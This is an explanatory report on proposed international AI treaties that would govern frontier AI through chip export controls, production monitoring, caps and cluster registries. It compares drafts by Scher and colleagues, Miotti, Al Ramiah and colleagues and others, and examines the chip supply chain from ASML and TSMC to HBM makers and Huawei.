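# Export controls and production monitoring of high-end AI chips as the main levers of an AI treaty

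## What is a high-end AI chip, and why build a treaty on it?

A high-end AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models in data centres. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States already restricts trade in such chips. Several groups have proposed treaties that would go further and limit the most advanced AI by limiting the computing power available for it. The treaties would do this mainly by monitoring or capping chip production and by controlling where companies may sell the chips and the machines that make them.

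### Training compute and the H100-equivalent

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its predictions improve. This takes a great deal of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP ("floating-point operation"), and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer uses, times the length of the run in seconds.

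Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed would perform 10²² operations (FLOP) in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run would take sixteen H100s a thousand years, or a hundred thousand H100s about two months.

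Because chips differ in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates a chip's value by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed instead, which seldom changes the ratio, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed. The unit's main weakness is that it relies on the peak speed in a chip's specifications, and slow memory or networking can keep the actual speed well below that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre in November 2026 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With one million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer could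 do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

Data-centre AI chips differ from gaming cards mainly in how fast they can exchange data with neighbouring chips. Both do fast parallel arithmetic, and the first wave of modern AI, in the early 2010s, ran on graphics processors. But no single chip could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a useful time, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, which pass large blocks of numbers to one another throughout the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a design for verifying limits on AI training, gives speeds of 900 gigabytes a second for the H100, a data-centre chip, and 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card of the same generation. At the lower speed, a cluster of gaming cards would spend much of its time waiting for data.

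The boundary is a matter of degree, though. Shavit cites work suggesting that large-scale training on gaming cards may be possible, though substantially more expensive and slower. Scher and colleagues see no sharp dividing line and would judge a cluster by its total capacity, whatever chips it contains. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, most processors outside data centres are currently too weak to need monitoring, but states would have to revise that judgement as training methods improve.

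### From design to server

A high-end AI chip comes about in five steps.

1. **Design.** Engineers draw up the circuits. The product of this step is a set of files.
2. **Logic die.** A fab, a factory that makes chips, prints the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer yields many dies, and the logic die is the piece that does the calculating.
3. **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** A memory maker produces stacks of fast memory, which hold the data and supply it to the logic die quickly enough to keep it busy.
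4. **Advanced packaging.** A packaging plant sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer of wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. The version from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC goes by the name CoWoS.
5. **Server.** An assembler mounts the finished chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and a data-centre operator links the servers into a cluster.

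Only the chip's design can be copied as a digital file, and everything after it is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in.

### The case for chips

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to computing power as a way to govern AI. Shavit turned the idea into a scheme for checking compliance with a treaty, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They note that AI development needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people, and ask which of these a government could control.

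Data and algorithms do badly on that test. Once someone has published a method, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file, so it has the same problem. Skilled people are hard to count or compare, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to them.

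A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, in buildings that cost up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Few firms can carry out the hardest manufacturing steps, so a small number of factories would account for nearly all new supply.

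Timing is another reason to build a treaty on chips. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Once a model is trained, people can copy its weights without anyone noticing, thieves can steal them, and a single copy may run on a handful of chips, so rules on the use of a dangerous model come late. Shavit would therefore act during training, when the activity is still large enough to see, as would Sastry and colleagues.

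Satellite images can show a data centre, but most large data centres do ordinary computing, and the images can't show which model an owner is training. A determined state might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need very large amounts of compute, as it has so far. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, much faster than chips got cheaper. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. Developers spend this much because of the "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as its size, data and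 training compute increase.

Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagree intensely about how long this will last, and notes that a single narrow ability often takes far less compute. Sastry and colleagues likewise list small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the things that chip controls would miss. Companies would hardly multiply their spending every year if scale did not pay off, so the trend is good evidence that more compute produces more capable models. It is much weaker evidence about the minimum compute needed to build a dangerous one. Treaty drafters need an estimate of that minimum, which keeps falling as algorithms improve.

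### Three jobs

Enforcing a treaty built on chips requires tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what owners do with the chips that inspectors know about. These tasks involve different work and are not equally difficult.

Starting at the fab, inspectors would record each new chip's identity and every change of owner in a chip registry until the chip reaches a data centre. They would then keep its record current until it is destroyed. Existing chips would be harder to find because companies bought them before there was a registry, and many lack the security features needed to verify their location. States would have to combine evidence from sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections to locate them.

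Checking how the hardware is used is necessary because the same hardware serves harmless and forbidden purposes. Most of the world's AI computing goes into running finished models for customers, and a state may want that to continue under a treaty that bans large training runs. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration, so nuclear inspectors have to examine what happens inside declared plants.

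In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner keeps a record of every training run, and inspectors pick chips at random and test whether the snapshots match the records. Suppose a forbidden run occupies a share *b* of a country's chips, and every chip in the run holds a snapshot of it. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors need to sample *s* chips, where

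*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *b*).

A 90 per cent chance of catching a run that uses one chip in a hundred requires sampling about 230 chips. If the run uses a fifth of the chips, sampling eleven is enough. Using fewer chips for more months hardly helps the cheat, because each extra month brings another round of sampling.

That is a light burden, but the formula covers only chips on the list. If a state keeps chips in an unlisted warehouse, inspectors could sample the listed ones for years and find nothing, so checking use is worth little unless the other two jobs succeed. The scheme also needs chips that a hostile owner cannot tamper with. Scher and colleagues do not trust current hardware to meet that standard and would start with on-site inspections, which MIRI says states could adopt almost immediately.

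### Stock, flow and breakout time

The stock of existing chips and the flow of new chips that factories add each year both matter to a treaty. How much each matters depends on how fast the flow is growing.

If inspectors tracked only the chips that left factories after a treaty began, they would be tracking about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power after one year and more than four-fifths after two, assuming steady growth at the recent rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the world held 100 units of AI computing power when the treaty began, about 60 of them would date from the previous year, and the next year would add about 150.

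Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer chips get faster, although untracked chips would still set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors could reliably detect. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their argument is stronger if the treaty's purpose is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. A hundred thousand hidden H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months whether the declared stock is one million or a hundred million. A cap on production would make the old stock matter even more, because with few new chips being made, the 100 units in the example would remain most of the world's computing power for years.

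Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the treaty. Under a treaty that bans training runs as large as Grok 4's, a state running approved services on 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could expel the inspectors and finish a forbidden run in about two months. Breakout would probably take longer, because developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments, rather than final training runs, took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the world had shut down the factories that could supply such chips, a state with none might need a decade or more to build what it lacks, according to Scher and colleagues.

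Destroying chips would therefore give other governments far more time to react, but everything useful the chips do would be lost. Scher and colleagues reject this option because they consider monitoring feasible. They would let the treaty's governing council limit annual production, so that no state could build up spare capacity before withdrawing.

### Binding the seller and the buyer

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or services to listed destinations or users. The main example is the American rules of October 2022, which stopped sales of the most capable AI chips to China. One government can impose or drop such a rule quickly, without anyone else's consent. The buyer's government has promised nothing, so it can still buy chips elsewhere, tolerate smuggling or fund its own factories. Export controls also don't limit the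 size of the models that the seller's own companies train.

A treaty obligation binds both the buyer and the seller. In Scher and colleagues' draft, no member may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment to make them, unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Buyers and sellers that belong to the treaty both accept inspection of what they do with the chips. States outside the treaty would normally get no chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works in a similar way for nuclear material. Suppliers promise not to pass on weapons, and states without weapons accept inspectors in exchange for civilian technology. CoCom, through which Western governments coordinated their export controls against the Communist bloc during the Cold War, bound the sellers to one another but placed no obligations on the buyers.

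A treaty needs the agreement of the country buying the chips. Shavit suggests that the prospect of looser US export controls might persuade China. Washington said it imposed the 2022 controls partly out of concern that China might use the chips for weapons or human rights abuses. If the two governments could agree on a set of permitted uses and verify that Chinese companies kept to them, the United States might be able to lift some of the restrictions.

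## What do the proposed treaties ask of chip makers and exporters?

The proposed treaties differ widely in what they would require of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines. A draft from 2023 has no binding rule on making or selling chips. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues covers every stage from chip fabrication to the data centre, and would stop AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

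### Production and sales

In the 2025 draft an Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only when all members agree. A technical body does the daily work, and either government can veto its decisions.

Under Article VI, which covers production, the technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might make them. Monitoring runs from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chip is installed in a declared data centre. If inspectors cannot monitor a plant, it must stop making AI chips until they can. An owner who no longer wants inspectors may close the plant or convert it to other work, under supervision.

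Chip sales between members have a "presumption of approval", meaning the technical body records the sale and lets it go ahead unless there is a reason to refuse. Sales to anyone outside the treaty have a presumption of denial.

Every transfer of a machine for making AI chips, even between members, needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, with no presumption of approval. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machine or leave the treaty. The United States could therefore veto a transfer from ASML to a Chinese fab. The rule also covers sales within a country, so China could veto a transfer from an American toolmaker to an American fab. Machines for making other chips move freely among members, but the same production lines often make both AI chips and smartphone chips. The veto's reach would depend on a list of equipment that the draft leaves to a future annex.

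Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because a fab can produce new chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then withdraw. Their draft treaty requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking machines, but they concede that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

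Exporters of ordinary processors would also face new rules. Members would need authorisation to sell outsiders chips made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, or the machines to make them. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor the chips, although Scher and colleagues mention a ban on remote access as a possible further step. They expect the right to own and make chips to give states a reason to join.

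A chip maker covered by the treaty could keep producing its current designs, but the draft would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to forbid.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic problem for any such treaty. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip fabs.

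### Declaring clusters

Article V concerns chip owners. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each member must find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a declared facility if it is not already in one, and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members must update it at least every 90 days.

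Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would be over the limit. The draft also treats a cluster as over the limit if its memory alone exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s.

Any later transfer of AI chips, even within a country, needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. Chip owners keep their property, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is.

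Scher and colleagues chose a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents as a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but small clusters are harder to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend, and would need two years for a forbidden training run. MIRI compares sixteen H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would reach well beyond the large AI companies.

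The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues think states could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but that moving smaller clusters could take longer because somebody might first have to build space for them. They also describe a staged version, in which members declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, sites above 10,000 in the next thirty, and progressively smaller sites after that. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but give a cheating state more time to hide chips.

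The two articles are also hard to reconcile on small holdings of chips. Article V lets anyone keep a small number of chips unmonitored, while Article VI has inspectors follow every new chip until it is in a declared cluster. Taken literally, these rules leave a small laboratory no way to buy a new chip for its own premises.

### Quotas, licences and self-reporting

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) relies more heavily on quotas. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training runs above a chosen size. Chip-producing countries would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. A company would need a licence to produce more than a set volume. If it exceeded its quota, it could be fined or lose its licence or its access to lithography machines and design software.

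Buyers would also have quotas. National export agencies would decide each licence application based on the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Every fab that makes high-performance AI chips would report its output and customers to an international registry. A separate watch list would cover what fabs buy, including EUV machines, design software, the masks that carry a chip's pattern, special gases and packaging equipment.

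Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Drug Enforcement Administration as one model for chip production quotas. It sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs from a forecast of legitimate use. A drug regulator can estimate medical need, but no agreed measure exists of how much AI computing the world legitimately needs, and they propose neither a figure nor a formula. Their examples of quota-setting producers are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They do not include China, which makes its own AI chips, and a cap that left it out would limit only its competitors. Their model for export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states agree on common lists of sensitive goods and each then applies them itself. They class that arrangement as non-binding, yet argue elsewhere that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI.

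*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty about AI models. States would report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware and would negotiate later over inspections and an international agency. The preamble supports efforts to safeguard the production and trade of such hardware, but no article requires a chip maker or exporter to do anything.

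Miotti was also the lead author of *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan that aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. The chip provisions it lists for the plan include a registry of chip locations, reports on computing use, identity checks on cloud customers, licences for developers, and switches for shutting hardware down. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), another of the eight, also has a registry, licences and shutdown switches, and adds tracking of chip production. The comparison lists neither production caps nor export controls for either plan.

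### A thousandfold difference in the limits

The limits on training vary even more than the rules on chips. The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Al Ramiah and colleagues set no limit, but mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap and Barten overstate this by listing it as a strict limit.

| Proposal | Training run regulated above | Training run forbidden above | Computing speed regulated above | Computing speed forbidden above |
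|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of older models) | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

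A company with 1,000 H100s running at half speed would cross 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. It would need 100,000 H100s to cross 10²⁷ in four months. The smaller cluster costs about $30 million and the larger about $3 billion, at the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen chips. A limit of 10²⁴ therefore restricts start-ups, universities and many governments, while only a few of the world's richest companies could exceed a limit of 10²⁷.

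The effects on models differ just as much. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵, the first of them GPT-4. No known run has passed 10²⁷, and Grok 4's used about half that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its training run would have been illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues but too small to need a licence under *A Narrow Path*.

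Scher and colleagues set their limit below the frontier because, they argue, nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be catastrophic. They also want a margin in case better algorithms make small runs more powerful. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. A limit of 10²⁷ provokes fewer objections and needs inspectors at fewer sites, but it would let developers train models somewhat larger than any now known.

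The two drafts that share the 10²⁴ figure treat existing models differently. Miotti would require states to ban the possession or use of any system above the limit, which would make GPT-4 and its successors illegal. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before the treaty and would forbid only large amounts of further training. They think a recall would be impossible because anyone can already download the weights of many such models.

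Miotti's limit on training compute rose a thousandfold in the two years between the 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path*, while frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, would have risen only 25-fold. But *A Narrow Path* is less lenient than its training limit suggests, because it also limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about the 8-bit peak of 5,000 H100s. If this speed limit applies to a whole cluster, the largest known data centre exceeds it 300-fold. A cluster just under the limit, running at half speed, would then need six years to reach the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the training limit did. Aguirre's speed limit instead caps how fast a finished AI system may run.

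All of these numbers would need revision as methods improve. Miotti provides for a yearly conference in Geneva. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

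### Monitoring, capping or banning production

A treaty could let factories make any number of AI chips under inspection, limit their yearly output, or stop production altogether. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses all three approaches. It generally requires monitoring, lets the Executive Council add a cap, and requires any plant that inspectors cannot monitor to stop production.

Monitoring is the least disruptive option, because people could keep running useful existing AI models on new chips. Scher and colleagues also expect little effect on other electronics, because inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. But if production continues freely, every member's stock of chips keeps growing and its breakout time gets shorter.

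A cap is meant to limit that danger. Scher and colleagues would set it high enough to replace ageing chips and allow a modest expansion for approved uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues have the broader aim of slowing the growth of AI computing everywhere, to give regulators time to develop safety tests and other controls. They would adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

Capping output is politically harder than inspecting it, because someone has to choose the number and divide it among competing companies and countries. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap is optional and the Executive Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could prevent a cap from ever taking effect. A government planning to withdraw would have good reason to block one. If the cap is meant to guard against withdrawal, writing an initial figure into the treaty would be safer.

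Scher and colleagues regard a complete ban on making new AI chips as the fallback if inspectors cannot track chips or stop smuggling. A ban would leave no new chips to divert, but the world would also lose their permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as the last resort, and consider it feasible because so few plants would have to stop.

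All of these options therefore need monitoring, and a government that doubts inspectors could do it has little reason to trust a cap. A cap is worth the political difficulty if the main fear is that a member will openly leave the treaty.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI, the advocacy group that published *A Narrow Path*, argues that a ban on new data centres within one country would amount to unilateral disarmament. It also objects that the ban would restrict only one of the things needed to build superintelligence, when governments could forbid building it directly. A treaty that binds both the United States and China largely avoids the first objection. The second also applies to caps and bans on chip production, because developers could look for ways to do more with the chips they have. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also forbid large training runs and restrict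 research on algorithms.

### Where the proposals put their effort

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in their eight proposals by purpose: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing new chips under monitoring, or finding hidden ones. They conclude that the proposals focus more on chips already under control than on new or hidden ones. Of the 34 kinds of policy they list, 15 deal with monitored chips, 11 with new chips and 8 with hidden ones.

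For hidden chips, that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the list has fewer policies for finding them than for checking monitored chips. The number of policies depends partly on how finely Koopmanschap and Barten divided them. The average proposal includes 47 per cent of the listed policies on hidden chips, the same share as for monitored chips, and 39 per cent of those on new chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten find production caps in only two of the eight proposals, those of Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues, and only those two include export controls on chipmaking machines. Four of the eight are studies of verification that leave the choice of rules to others, so they would not be expected to propose caps. The lack of caps matters more in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which set limits on training but would let the supply of chips grow. *Keep the Future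 Human* also has no listed method for finding hidden chips.

The classification contains some errors. It omits the registry of chip locations from Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposals, although they propose to record where each chip is in use. It also omits finding hidden chips, although they mention satellites and energy monitoring as possible tools. The first omission is odd, because Koopmanschap co-wrote the Al Ramiah paper.

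Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. They are more confident about enforcement for new chips, because few companies can make them. They count one maker of EUV machines and three of HBM, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic dies. They assess only technical feasibility and leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes.

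## Who can make these chips, and could anyone else start?

Outside China, nearly every high-end AI chip depends on ASML, TSMC and one of three memory makers, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that inspectors could track new chips. China designs and makes AI chips of its own, but they are much slower than Nvidia's, and in 2026 many still contain foreign memory.

### The suppliers at each step

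Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing. The HBM figures below are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). They total 101 per cent, presumably because of rounding. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

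| Step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Used by the four American designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (United States); Huawei (China) | no single figure | not applicable |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | no estimate |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | about 12% |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | 50%, 33%, 18% | over 90% |
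| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | nearly all CoWoS | over 90% |

Design is the easiest step to enter, because it takes engineers and software but no factory. An experienced team could probably produce a first chip in two or three years. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla have their own designs, as do the Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Cambricon was aiming for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it has to compete with Huawei for factory capacity and memory. Halting AI chip design would do little damage to other industries, but it would be hard to police, and new designers add nothing to the world's supply unless a factory has room for their orders.

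Experts doubt that China could build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Halting ASML's sales of these machines would hurt everyone who needs advanced chips, including the makers of phones, personal computers and memory. It would also take effect slowly, because TSMC and the memory makers would keep using the machines they already own.

SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), is the best test of how fast a newcomer can catch up in making logic dies. It has money, staff and a guaranteed customer in Huawei, yet Epoch AI expects its dies to hold only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's until at least 2030. A country with no chip industry would be much further behind, so the decade or more that Scher and colleagues allow for starting from nothing looks reasonable.

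An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, a computer's ordinary working memory, stacked and wired together vertically, so a newcomer has to make good DRAM before it can attempt HBM. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E output was usable, according to Hess (2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. An established DRAM maker would probably need several years to make HBM.

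Packaging capacity looks quicker to build. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. A newcomer would be slower than TSMC, but China already has large packaging firms with decades of experience, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Such firms may be able to reach useful volumes within a few years.

### Where a halt would do least harm

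Epoch AI's component data show which of these steps serve mainly AI. Its researchers use company accounts to estimate how many AI chips each designer produced, multiply that by the number of each part in a chip, and divide by the world's supply of that part.

The difference between 12 per cent and 90 per cent in the table matters for a treaty because it affects how much other production a ban would stop. If governments stopped all production of advanced logic dies, about 88 of every 100 wafers lost would have gone to phones, personal computers, network equipment and other uses outside the four designers' AI chips. If they stopped HBM or CoWoS packaging instead, less than 10 per cent of the lost output would have gone to uses outside those chips. Some of that would also have been for AI chips, because it includes purchases by Chinese buyers and smaller designers that Epoch AI does not track.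 In late 2024, for example, the share of HBM going to buyers other than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon rose to about 38 per cent, which Epoch AI links to Chinese firms stockpiling before American export controls took effect.

These estimates rest on assumed prices and assumed shares of faulty dies. The four designers' share of packaging also fell to between 80 and 85 per cent as TSMC expanded during 2025, according to Epoch AI. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion that HBM and packaging are the steps where a treaty could restrict AI chips with the least harm to phones and computers.

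A halt in HBM production might even help phone and computer makers, because HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. When SK hynix had trouble with HBM4, the newest generation, it moved some capacity to memory for servers and portable devices, according to the market researcher TrendForce (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Ordinary memory is in short supply. World DRAM sales reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5 per cent from the previous quarter, and phone and computer makers can hardly absorb more price rises, according to a report based on TrendForce's figures (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

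HBM is a small part of that market. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. If Micron kept its 18 per cent share, the total was about $20 billion, or a tenth of all DRAM sales. The three suppliers would still lose a lot of income.

A halt would also take effect sooner at the later steps. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic dies about sixteen weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Stopping packaging would therefore cut off new chips in about two months, and stopping logic die production would do so in about four, or later if companies had stocks of parts.

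The scarcest component limits how many chips the industry can make. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM became the scarcest during 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, that the shortage would probably last through 2027, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines. A cap on HBM below current output would therefore reduce chip production almost at once, whereas a cap on logic dies would have to cut far into other industries' supply or ration AI designers separately. The case for leaving logic dies uncapped may weaken, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI will take a growing share of the most advanced wafers.

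One way designers could get round a cap on HBM is to put less memory in each chip. They already have a reason to economise, because HBM made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes for its Rubin Ultra, after first planning about a terabyte. That change would let the same quantity of HBM supply several times as many chips.

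The other option is to use different memory. Epoch AI expects half of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. This memory supplies data more slowly than HBM, so Huawei intends the chip for the stage of running a model that reads the user's input, where calculation matters more than memory speed. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors recognise AI chips partly by their HBM. A treaty that relied on HBM alone to identify them would miss the 950PR, and a cap on LPDDR would directly affect phone production.

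A newcomer could enter packaging more easily than HBM, so HBM is probably the better place for a cap. Inspectors would still need to watch the logic dies, because every AI chip has one.

### What China makes now

Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 3 per cent of the total for the five designers whose sales Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei).

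Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their computing power would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's share of computing power has hardly changed despite this growth. It would be 3.7 per cent of the two companies' combined total, and lower with Google, Amazon and AMD included.

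Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rated the previous Ascend, the 910C, at 60 per cent of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. If a 950 with high-bandwidth memory costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and offers no more memory speed per dollar.

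Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them at high speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, the chips cannot all exchange data at full speed, so performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works, and its software has been a weakness. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

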